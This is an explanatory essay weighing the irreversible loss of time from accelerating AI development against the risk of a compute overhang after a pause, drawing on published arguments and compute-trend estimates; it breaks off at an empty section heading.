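# Irreversible Loss of Time versus a Manageable Compute Overhang in AI Development

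## The argument and the terms it uses

In debates about how fast to develop artificial intelligence, a *compute overhang* is computing power that developers own or could quickly buy but do not yet use for their most advanced models. Some people favour scaling AI up early and steadily to keep this overhang small. They argue that if developers hold back while factories keep making chips, the overhang grows, and whoever eventually uses it could produce a jump in capability that nobody has prepared for. Opponents answer that scaling early uses up time that nobody can get back, whereas governments and companies might still be able to control a stock of idle chips.

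### Timelines, takeoff and compute

A *timeline* is the time left until AI reaches a stated level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Someone with short timelines expects AGI within a few years.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It may take weeks or many years. Whatever its length, it may be smooth or come in jumps, so a takeoff that lasts a decade could still contain one large leap. Writers are imprecise about when it starts, and some include the period just before AGI, when systems are already very powerful.

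*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running is the computation needed each time somebody gives the model a task. Much the same hardware can do both.

A *pause* temporarily stops increases in the capability of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), usually by banning training runs above a set size. During a pause, people can still use existing models and do research on algorithms. *Pacing* limits how fast frontier capability rises without halting it. For example, keeping a cap on the size of training runs fixed for two years is a pause, while raising it slightly every few months is a form of pacing.

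### Two meanings of "compute overhang"

The phrase has two common meanings, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

In current discussions of pauses, "overhang" usually means compute that developers could add to training before advanced AI exists. Suppose a rule caps every training run at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Chipmakers keep delivering chips, and after three years the leading developer could carry out a run of 10^27. When the rule lapses, that developer can increase its training compute tenfold in one step, without first doing runs of intermediate size. Even without a rule, developers have an overhang if they spend much less on training than they could.

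The older sense concerns compute left over once advanced AI exists. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes new algorithms using existing hardware so much more efficiently than the old ones did that an AGI needs only a small fraction of the machines available. If the first AGI needs one per cent of the world's AI chips, the full stock could run a hundred copies. If those copies then find an algorithm that needs a tenth of the compute, the same chips could run a thousand. As evidence that algorithms can improve this much, the entry cites a 2010 report by a US presidential advisory council, which describes a benchmark problem in production planning that computers could solve about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

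A ban on large training runs directly widens the first gap for as long as the ban lasts and the supply of chips grows. The second gap can open without a ban, depending on how much hardware exists when AGI arrives and how inefficient the first AGI's algorithms are.

### The case for scaling early

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the best-known short version of the case in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (Altman, 2023). He described a two-by-two matrix in which AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He preferred an early date because coordination seemed easier on a short timeline and takeoff seemed more likely to be slow "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow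 takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

In the same post, Altman said that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. He also held that safety research often has to advance together with capability, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. His plan was therefore to approach AGI quickly and slow down during the dangerous period.

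It is less clear which overhang Altman meant. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that if AGI came soon, developers would reach it well before they had spent all they could on compute, leaving a large overhang. This seems right in the training sense of the word. Another commenter thought Altman meant hardware progress, and argued that if developers put off work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that an AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop. On that reading, which is closer to the older sense, an early AGI does leave less compute to exploit, because the world has less of it and the AGI needs a larger share.

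In June 2023, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) filled in the steps that Altman's paragraph leaves out. Neither Hadshar nor Lintz worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument, but they wanted to state it well enough that Altman would recognise it as his own.

They first argue that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer because society has time to respond to each new capability and to coordinate once the danger is clear, and no single jump carries AI past existing safety measures. Continuity also helps with *alignment*, making AI systems pursue what people intend, because researchers can use each generation of models to help align the next. Their example was GPT-5 helping to align GPT-6. They concede that a slow takeoff lets more developers get hold of powerful models than if one laboratory leapt far ahead, but they think short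 timelines reduce this problem by keeping the lead with a few Western companies.

Hadshar and Lintz concede that, of two futures with equally slow and continuous takeoffs, the one that begins much later "seems to strictly dominate" the one that begins soon, because it has all the same advantages and more time to prepare. In the abstract, they believe it does. The case for short timelines therefore has to be that a slow takeoff is *more likely* if AGI comes early, not that short timelines are good in themselves. Much of the later argument depends on this concession.

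They give two reasons for thinking so. The first is that coordination was easier in 2023 than they expected it to be later. There were only a handful of frontier laboratories, all of them Western and most of them openly supportive of safety work, and frontier training needed so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it. They expected more laboratories later, some of them Chinese and some less cautious. The second reason is that they thought the overhang was plausibly low in 2023 compared with what it might become. A breakthrough in computing technology, a sudden influx of capital, or regulation could enlarge it. They note that a moratorium on large training runs translates directly into a larger overhang.

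Even if all this is right, the gain from a slower takeoff has to outweigh the loss of time beforehand. Hadshar and Lintz reply that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, legislators tend to act only once they have something to react to, and the public adapts to AI by encountering it. It can then be sensible to give up time before takeoff to gain time during it.

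Suppose each month of delay before takeoff shortens the takeoff by *r* months, and a month of takeoff is worth *v* earlier months. Delay is then worthwhile only if *r* × *v* is less than 1. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed that algorithms matter about as much as hardware improvements, so that a six-month pause would shorten the takeoff by three months. That makes *r* one half, so delay stops being worthwhile once a month of takeoff is worth more than two earlier months. Another commenter thought that for alignment research it was worth ten. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how someone who cares a great deal about safety could oppose a pause. This case against a pause depends on delay shortening the takeoff. If it did not, *r* would be zero, *v* would no longer matter, and the result would be the late, slow future that Hadshar and Lintz agree is best.

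Hadshar and Lintz infer from this trade that a leading laboratory might do well to use up all the available overhang on purpose, accepting an earlier AGI for the sake of smoother progress afterwards. The plan also depends on people getting through even a slow takeoff safely. The hope is that developers will slow down together once tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and that AI assistants will do much of the alignment research. Hadshar and Lintz say this is the part they understand least.

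A reader soon objected in the comments that a company can bring AGI forward but cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. If so, bringing AGI forward almost certainly loses time without ensuring a slower takeoff.

### The opposing argument

In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) made the core of the reply a month before Hadshar and Lintz wrote. Gloor divided the growth of training compute into two phases. During the *ramp-up*, training runs grow because developers are willing to spend more and compute becomes more efficient. Once spending reaches the most the leading developer will pay, the field has *ramped up*, and how fast training runs grow depends mainly on how fast chips get cheaper.

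The distinction matters because scaling early can slow a later takeoff only if transformative AI arrives after the ramp-up. If it arrives during the ramp-up, developers can still raise their spending a lot, whatever they did before, and hurrying has mostly brought the date closer. Gloor therefore thinks that anyone who opposes limits on training for the sake of a slower takeoff must either be confident that transformative AI is a long way off or accept a worse outcome if it comes soon in exchange for a better one if it comes late.

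Gloor distrusted that exchange because one mistake is much worse than the other. Slowing down too late is "irrecoverably bad", he wrote, whereas slowing down too early "might still be fine". If transformative AI is more than a decade away even without limits, a few developers evading the limits matters little, since they cannot yet do catastrophic damage. He also doubted that the world could wait until the danger was unmistakable before slowing down. Algorithms keep improving under any limit on compute, so a slowdown that starts when the danger is close cannot hold it off for long, and buying more time requires starting earlier.

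Gloor granted the other side that we might plausibly prefer a world in which someone had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years before it appeared. Capabilities would be further ahead today, but alignment researchers would have had something useful to study all that time. He thought the comparison was a poor guide to 2023, though, in part because nobody knew whether the ramp-up then under way would itself end in transformative AI.

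Set out in full, the argument against accelerating to shrink an overhang has four premises:

1. Acceleration spends time that nobody can recover.
2. An overhang does harm only if developers use it up quickly.
3. Chip controls, monitoring or staged scaling could prevent developers from using it up quickly.
4. When one harm is irreversible and the other manageable, one should risk the manageable one.

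It follows that one should not accelerate in order to shrink the overhang.

The first premise is about *irreversible loss*, which means losing something that no later decision can restore without unacceptable sacrifice. If a company builds a model a year sooner than it otherwise would, it cannot later give that year back to the people who were preparing for the model.

The second separates the size of the overhang from the rate at which developers draw on it. The danger comes not from unused chips themselves but from *catch-up*, the faster-than-normal progress that follows when a restriction ends and developers use whatever accumulated during it.

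The third premise is only that measures such as chip controls, monitoring and staged scaling could limit catch-up. Chip controls and monitoring are part of *compute governance*, which means regulating AI development by counting, licensing, inspecting or limiting chips and data centres. *Staged scaling* means raising the permitted scale of development in steps, on a schedule or after safety checks, so that the end of a restriction does not release all the held-back development at once. Critics most strongly question whether governments would keep such measures in place for years despite commercial and military pressure.

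The fourth is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. It relies on *option value*, the extra value a choice has because it keeps other choices open until more is known.

Hadshar and Lintz listed the feasibility of slowing AI down "without increasing compute overhang" among the points on which their case depends. The second and third premises make that question less decisive, because a slowdown may enlarge the overhang considerably and still do no harm if developers draw on it gradually. In terms of the trade between time now and time later, the opponents claim that policy can push *r* towards zero.

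The conclusion removes only one reason for speed, the idea that going faster now is itself a safety measure. It is not a case for a pause, and someone could accept it and still want to move fast for other reasons, such as earlier cures for disease or fear of a rival state.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

In 2023 a deliberate slowdown was largely hypothetical. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support the tools for it. Two months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly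 reduce the risk. His argument is close to Hadshar and Lintz's point about the value of late time, and he believes that the valuable time has begun. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Altman responded favourably, and White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

Any such limit raises the overhang issue again, because developers will have compute that they are not allowed to use to push the frontier. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the related argument that a pause would be a blunder because progress would resume later from a worse position. Leicht finds pacing more promising, though still undefined in practice. Amodei also rejects a pause, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants one on AI research and development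 as soon as possible, to buy time for an agreement with China.

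## Which losses cannot be undone

Calendar time passes at the same rate whether an AI company hurries or waits, but hurrying changes the order of events. A capability that would have come after some piece of preparation then comes before it, and nobody can later reverse that order.

Losses also differ in how reversible they are. A loss is *strictly irreversible* if no later decision could restore what was lost, no matter how much anyone spent. It is *hard to reverse* if people could restore what was lost, but only with great expense, long effort or coercion. It is *reversible* if an ordinary decision would undo most of it. In the first premise, "irreversible loss" includes both strictly irreversible losses and those that would be too hard to reverse. People can reasonably disagree about how hard is too hard.

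### What acceleration puts out of reach

Suppose a model able to break into most company networks would normally appear in 2030, and software firms need until 2029 to repair the weaknesses it would exploit. If developers bring the model forward to 2028, the firms can still finish in 2029, but the model will already have been available for a year. The firms cannot regain their head start, though the harm from losing it may be large or small. They lose almost nothing if nobody uses the model for an attack before the repairs are finished, but if somebody uses it to shut down a hospital, later repairs will not undo the harm to patients.

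If developers lose control of AI, they might have no chance to catch up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, expects AI systems to eventually do much of the safety research and thinks this will help a great deal, but how much time those systems have will still matter.

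Acceleration also produces things that are hard to withdraw. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. While a company keeps the file on its own servers, it can withdraw the model within hours. Once it publishes the file, anyone may hold a copy, and nobody can recall them all, although newer models will make the copies less important.

Published methods are just as hard to take back. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a critique of the overhang argument by the London AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on language models, knew the technique a few years before most of the field did, and progress was much slower as a result. Once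 the technique became public, laboratories began training models to reason this way.

One commenter disputes this history, arguing that chain-of-thought prompting caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, that people inside the laboratories had often discussed it, and that the delay made almost no difference to timelines. The damage from publishing a method depends on how long the world would otherwise have gone without it. If the commenter is right, publication was irreversible but nearly harmless, because others were about to find the same thing.

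Factories are different, because a government can close a chip plant or a data centre, or its owners can turn it to other work. This loss can be reversed, but the owners would lose a lot of money and would probably fight the decision.

### Does a year of acceleration cost a year?

The first premise seems to imply that if developers move AI forward by a year, the world has a year less to prepare. This is exactly right under simple assumptions. If capability grows exponentially at a rate *k* per year, a discovery that multiplies capability by *m* brings every later milestone forward by ln(*m*)/*k* years. For example, if capability doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it overnight brings AGI one year closer, whether it comes in the first year or the ninth.

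Conjecture thought the loss could be much larger than it looks, because early gains compound. Its post includes a graph in which a slight lift to an exponential curve brings the first lethal AGI much closer. Several commenters objected to the graph, and one pointed out that the "slight" lift equalled a third to a half of all the progress remaining before catastrophe. Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and compounds at 20 per cent a year. The $2 billion would become about $12 billion after ten years. But on an exponential curve everything else grows in the same proportion, so the date of AGI moves earlier only by the time the field would have needed to make the same gain without the discovery.

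The same is true of any process in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. Skipping ahead by a year brings every later milestone forward by exactly a year. The time lost can be more than a year if the early advance also attracts additional money and people, or less if other things that AI needs do not arrive any sooner.

The best-known defence of acceleration on this point relies on the second possibility, and comes from the same reply that disputed the history of chain-of-thought prompting. The writer was almost certainly Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, since the reply uses the first person to explain a passage that Conjecture had quoted from him. Christiano claimed that "faster AI progress now tends to lead to slower AI progress later". He found it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would shorten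 the whole timeline by only half a year.

He gave several reasons why later progress would slow. Investment grows gradually, chips improve, people train for the field, and companies learn to build products. An impressive model speeds all of this up, but by less than a year, because each process takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needs both much more investment and many new data centres and engineers, and that either would take ten years at the usual pace. An impressive product brings in investors a year early, so the money is there after nine years, but it speeds up the building and training by only half a year. AGI then arrives after nine and a half years.

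Christiano also thought that researchers use up easy improvements. He guessed that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, the field might have reached its 2023 level by about 2018. But further scaling would have gone more slowly, because developers would already have been doing larger training runs and found the obvious improvements. The world would also have had longer to respond.

On these numbers, acceleration loses a year of early time and gains back half a year later, when AI is more capable. If later years are worth twice as much as early ones, the loss and gain cancel out. This is the break-even point *r* × *v* = 1 in Hadshar and Lintz's trade, with *r* at one half and *v* at two. Christiano thought acceleration had probably changed from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that the later slowdown only "claws back a lot of the apparent costs".

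The half-year figure is a guess, and a dispute about ChatGPT shows how hard such guesses are to check. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends Christiano's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, in which people's ratings teach a model how to answer. A critic argued in the comments that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had made such an impression because people had underestimated language models, and that GPT-4's release would probably have corrected them anyway.

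The two then estimated how much sooner the $10 billion would bring AGI. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money was 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano estimated that OpenAI would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. The critic thought the delay would have been eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and partly because ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse. Two well-informed people therefore gave estimates for the same product that differed by a factor of at least two, and perhaps sixteen.

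Some evidence also counts against a later slowdown. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, described unpublished work comparing two models. In the first, progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, so an unusually large advance today does not change what to expect in ten years. In the second, advances of random size arrive at random times and build on one another, so an early advance keeps progress ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Using data from AI and other technologies, the group found no sign that a large advance affected the later rate of progress, which favours the second model. The researcher warned that the dataset was small, that the group had done no rigorous statistics, and that progress in the technologies studied was not yet slowing down.

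Another commenter described a case in which acceleration would lose no time. AGI is certain to arrive in exactly ten years, and pressing a button makes five years of research happen at once, followed by a five-year halt, after which everything resumes as before. The date of AGI stays the same, and people have better models to study during the halt. At the other extreme, using up the existing unused capability might be enough to bring AGI immediately. Real acceleration falls between these two cases. It is closer to the first if developers would soon have made the advance anyway and if the advance does not attract new money or produce new ideas.

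By 2026 one part of Christiano's case had weakened. Several of the slow processes he listed involve people entering the field, gaining experience and building things. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. To the extent that this continues, advances now speed up later research, so less of the lost time is recovered later. But factories and power stations still take years to build, so some of the effect Christiano described probably remains.

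People therefore need not lose a full year when AI development accelerates by a year, but they will usually lose some time, and they cannot get it back.

### Early months and late months

The first premise treats all months as equally valuable. Most writers on both sides of the overhang argument agree with Hadshar and Lintz that late months are worth more.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that time for safety research is especially valuable in the first year or so after AGI is built. Before then, researchers have to work on earlier systems and hope that what they learn will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails, and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks to months, then fast progress for perhaps a year. After that,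 researchers have solved the easiest problems, and progress falls back to about its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. These phases are assumptions of his timing model, in which the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deployment. If the assumptions hold, a long pause after AGI arrives would not keep yielding the same benefit.

Amodei uses a similar idea to defend what developers did in 2023. He writes that the question about a pause then was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models could not act coherently in the world as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems seemed to him like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can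 go wrong, so he expects extra time to help now if developers use it for alignment.

Amodei's company spent 2023 building frontier models, so he has an obvious interest in believing that a pause would have achieved little. Christiano had past work to defend, but in his reply to Conjecture he judged that faster progress had probably become harmful by 2023. He still allowed for something like Amodei's conclusion. He said it was fairly likely he would later decide that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly. In that case, faster progress in 2023 might have been beneficial.

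If Amodei is right, the time that developers used up in 2023 was irrecoverable but worth little, like an hour spent waiting for a train. The first premise can therefore be true without giving anyone a strong reason to go slowly. The case for going slowly also requires that the lost time was valuable, which is doubtful for alignment experiments on early models.

But researchers and governments could have used the time for other work, such as information security and alignment. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that adequate protection would require huge advances in several areas. He said that information security alone could take years to build up, and that nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would come. He thought even decades might not be enough, yet he saw a serious chance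 (over 10 per cent) of transformative AI within a few years. He wrote that if the choice were his, "the world would pause now".

Some of this work does not depend on having advanced models. If a company needs four years to secure its computers against a hostile state, it needs them whether its models are weak or strong, unless AI can speed up the work. The company mainly needs time before dangerous AI arrives, so if Christiano's figure is right, it loses half a year when AI is accelerated by a year. The same acceleration gives an alignment researcher half a year of studying strong models in place of a year of studying weak ones, which may be more useful.

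How much a lost month matters also depends on how many people are using it to prepare. One estimate, from another comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, is that speeding up AI by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good, because safety research is only one of several kinds of preparation under way. The commenter thought the ratio had been much lower in the past, when there was little useful preparation, and would rise as the rest of the world began to adapt.

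Amodei's argument counts against acceleration in 2026. If researchers can now learn a lot from existing models, developers who rush to build more dangerous ones use up the time he considers most valuable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a similar concern from Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two AI forecasters who published a plan in July for slowing development. They want the transition to superintelligence to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" rather than one, which would give society more time to deal with problems such as loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment.

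Nobody can be sure at the time whether a given month is early or late in the development of dangerous AI. In 2023, Christiano made an exception to his tolerance of faster progress, saying that acceleration could do serious harm if catastrophically dangerous AI was very close. Losing an early year does little harm only if many more years follow, or if people later slow down enough to make good use of the more capable models. Developers who use up the early time expecting a long, careful period later cannot recover that time if the careful period never comes.

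### What delay loses for good

Going slowly also causes losses that no later decision can reverse, and the clearest case is people who die before a treatment arrives. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI eventually produces cures, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay.

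Only some of the 62 million people who die each year would live if AI came a year sooner. Bostrom himself does not expect systems just short of AGI to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. During a pause in frontier training, researchers can also keep using existing models to look for drugs. And if Christiano is right that moving AI forward by a year brings AGI only half a year closer, then holding it back by a year may also delay cures by less than a year. People who use the half-year figure to argue that acceleration does less harm should also use it when they count the deaths caused by delay.

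Bostrom points out that old and sick people stand to lose more from waiting than the young and healthy. A delay that makes little difference to a healthy twenty-year-old may deprive someone with a fatal illness of every benefit AI could have brought. Poor people, and others with a low quality of life, also have more to gain from AI arriving early.

A second possible loss is a technological lead over a rival. Carlsmith worries that efforts at restraint could unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments, and Amodei wants coordinated pacing partly because he thinks it could preserve the United States' lead. A country that has fallen behind can usually catch up by spending more or by copying the leader. The loss becomes irreversible only if the rival uses its lead to secure a permanent advantage, for example by disabling other countries' AI projects. A delay that binds both sides equally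 need not change the lead, so this danger comes mainly from one-sided restraint.

Delay may also mean losing the chance to coordinate while there are only a few developers. Hadshar and Lintz argued that a handful of similar companies can agree on a slowdown more easily than many companies in rival countries can. Governments could in principle reduce the number of developers again by licensing them or forcing mergers, but this would be slow and contentious. Acceleration can make coordination harder even sooner than waiting would, because a successful product can draw new developers into the field. The critic who argued with Christiano about ChatGPT worried most about this effect, and in particular about Microsoft and Google racing each other towards AGI.

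The next loss is public credibility. If governments stop AI development because of a danger that does not appear, people may be less willing to listen the next time. Carlsmith lists backlash and polarisation among the possible results of badly judged restraint. Gloor gives this risk little weight in saying that slowing down too early "might still be fine". Advocates of restraint could probably regain credibility once new evidence of danger appeared, since people often change their minds after an accident, but that accident might be the disaster they had hoped to prevent.

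A temporary ban may also become permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on extending the lives of its nuclear power stations. That summer parliament voted to abandon nuclear power, and the last three reactors closed in 2023. A temporary ban on AI development could also become permanent if governments demanded proof of safety that nobody knew how to provide. A compute overhang would make this more likely, because officials who feared a sudden jump in AI capabilities would have a reason to keep renewing the ban.

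Other moratoriums have ended on time. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and early the next year scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules under which most of the work could resume. Even an indefinite ban can be repealed by a later government, though this is difficult, but repeal cannot help the people who died while the ban was in force.

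The table sorts the losses on both sides by how final they are.

| | Losses from accelerating | Losses from delaying |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly irreversible | Preparation that would have come before a capability; the ability to recall published weights and methods; lives lost in a disaster that more preparation would have prevented | Lives of people who die before a treatment arrives; a lead that a rival turns into a permanent advantage |
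| Costly to reverse | Factories and data centres built for a faster pace; a small group of developers, if early success attracts more | An ordinary technological lead; a small group of developers, if it grows with time; public credibility; an entrenched ban |
| Reversible | Access to a model that its developer still keeps on its own servers | Technical progress that developers can make up after a short pause |

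Hurrying and not hurrying both cause irreversible losses, so the fact that lost time never returns doesn't settle the matter by itself. Calling one course "acceleration" and the other "normal progress" doesn't help either, because a world that doesn't hurry still gets its medicines later than one that does, and some people die who would have lived.

The possible losses still differ in size. A delay causes deaths for as long as it lasts but leaves people able to change course, which nobody could do after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Bostrom deliberately sets this difference aside by considering only the interests of people who are already alive. They would lose the rest of their lives whether they died in an AI catastrophe or of an untreated disease, and he concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking for the chance of a much longer life. He acknowledges that the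 risk of extinction becomes the central concern for anyone who also counts future generations. On that view, a small reduction in the risk could justify a long delay.

Technical progress is the easiest of these losses to recover. People who fear an overhang have to agree, because their objection is that developers would make up the missing progress too quickly once a pause ended.

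## How large an overhang could grow and how fast it could be used

How much lost progress developers could make up after a pause depends on what accumulates during it. Chips get better, factories make more of them, developers become willing to spend more on training, and researchers find better algorithms. These gains multiply. If chips do twice as much work per dollar and a developer spends three times as much on a training run, the run has six times the compute. If a new algorithm also gets the same result from half the compute, the run is equivalent to one using the old algorithm with twelve times the original compute.

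The size of a training run is limited both by how many chips have been made and by how much a developer is willing to spend on using them, so an increase in one may not allow a larger run without an increase in the other.

### What accumulates under different restrictions

| | Cap on the size of training runs | Halt to all frontier research | Halt to chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Keeps improving | Keeps improving, but more slowly if AI companies buy fewer chips | Designs may improve, but nobody can make the new chips |
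| Number of chips | Keeps growing while people pay to use existing models | Keeps growing until existing models meet most of the demand | Stays the same, then falls as chips wear out |
| Willingness to spend on training | Grows if existing models earn more money | Falls if investors expect the halt to last | May grow, with developers taking over chips that now do other work |
| Algorithms | Keep improving, apart from those that need large runs | Mostly stop improving, apart from secret work and savings in running costs | Keep improving |

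A cap on training runs leaves the most room for an overhang, because it stops only the large runs. Researchers can still test ideas on smaller runs, although they might find less than usual. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), algorithms that help equally at every scale account for only a minor share of past gains in efficiency. Much of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer that language models use today, and from better balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help more as runs get larger. Under a cap, researchers would get little benefit from such a method and might not notice its value. But if they did find one, the first large run after the cap ended would get the full benefit at once.

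A halt to all frontier research would stop most work on algorithms as well as large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of this kind, which would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current AI. People would probably still look for cheaper ways to run existing models, and some of those savings would carry over to training.

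If governments halted chip production instead, algorithmic improvements would accumulate while the stock of hardware stayed the same. Leading developers could still get more compute by outbidding other users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. In principle, OpenAI could therefore have expanded its compute seven- to tenfold without new chips, but only by taking every chip from everyone else.

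### The calculation for a three-year pause

A commenter on LessWrong estimated how much larger a training run could be after a three-year pause. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was about four times as good as the 3090 at running AI models. If Nvidia released three more generations during the pause, each four times better than the last, a dollar would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute. The commenter compared this gain alone to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware, so the commenter allowed another factor of 64 for them, bringing the total to 4,096. Spending on the largest runs had been tripling each year, but the commenter cautiously assumed it would only double. Over three years that gave another factor of 8, for a total of 32,768, usually rounded to 32,000.

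The estimate for chips was much too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three new generations take about six years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, or a factor of only 3.3 over three years.

The factor for algorithms is more plausible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that better algorithms have made training more than 10,000 times as efficient in ten years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, or 16-fold over three years. A factor of 64 would require a fourfold improvement each year, which is possible if progress has sped up since. The commenter underestimated the growth in spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year.

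| Growth over three years | LessWrong calculation | More recent trends |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 16 or more |
| Spending on a training run | 8 | 43 |
| Total | about 32,000 | about 2,300 or more |

A factor of 2,300 is still enormous, but developers would have made nearly all of this progress without a pause. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. Multiplied by a 16-fold gain from algorithms, that comes to 2,000. So if nothing slows down during a pause, the overhang at the end is about as large as the progress the pause prevented. The commenter's number is alarming only if developers could make those three years of progress much faster after the pause.

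### Whether chipmakers would keep building

The commenter was replying to an August 2023 LessWrong essay, which argued that developers were unlikely to catch up quickly. It predicted that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress needs. If companies could not train larger models, investors would put less money into chip design and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the steps missed during a pause would also have to happen in order. For example, a company cannot fill a data centre with chips before building it, or learn from a large training run before doing one.

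The essay cited the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence that a pause would not remove all the bottlenecks at once. But the commenter thought the shortage pointed to a spike after a pause, since three years of production would relieve it. Another suggestion in the discussion was that Nvidia, which had little competition, was keeping supply low to raise its profits.

The commenter also denied that a few laboratories drive the whole chip market, arguing that Nvidia grew by selling graphics cards for video games and that people would keep using existing AI models during a pause. Other readers added that companies with existing plans would take years to cut their chip research, and that few people would leave the field unless they expected a very long pause. One of them thought that a pause on only the largest training runs would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem.

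Recent figures support the idea that chip production would continue, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are highly uncertain, but the market also shows signs of a shortage. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) reports that rents for four-year-old Nvidia chips had begun to rise sharply after falling for years. If customers want more computing than existing chips can provide, chipmakers could lose some of their sales for training and still sell everything they make.

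This demand is less certain to last through a long pause. Part of the growth comes from new models that can do more work, especially *agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If the models stopped improving, people would eventually run out of new uses for them. The builders also depend increasingly on outside money. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders who had counted on much better models might refuse to finance the next round of construction. A cap that investors expected to end in a year would probably have little effect on construction, but an indefinite halt could reduce it a lot.

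### How long it takes to use more compute

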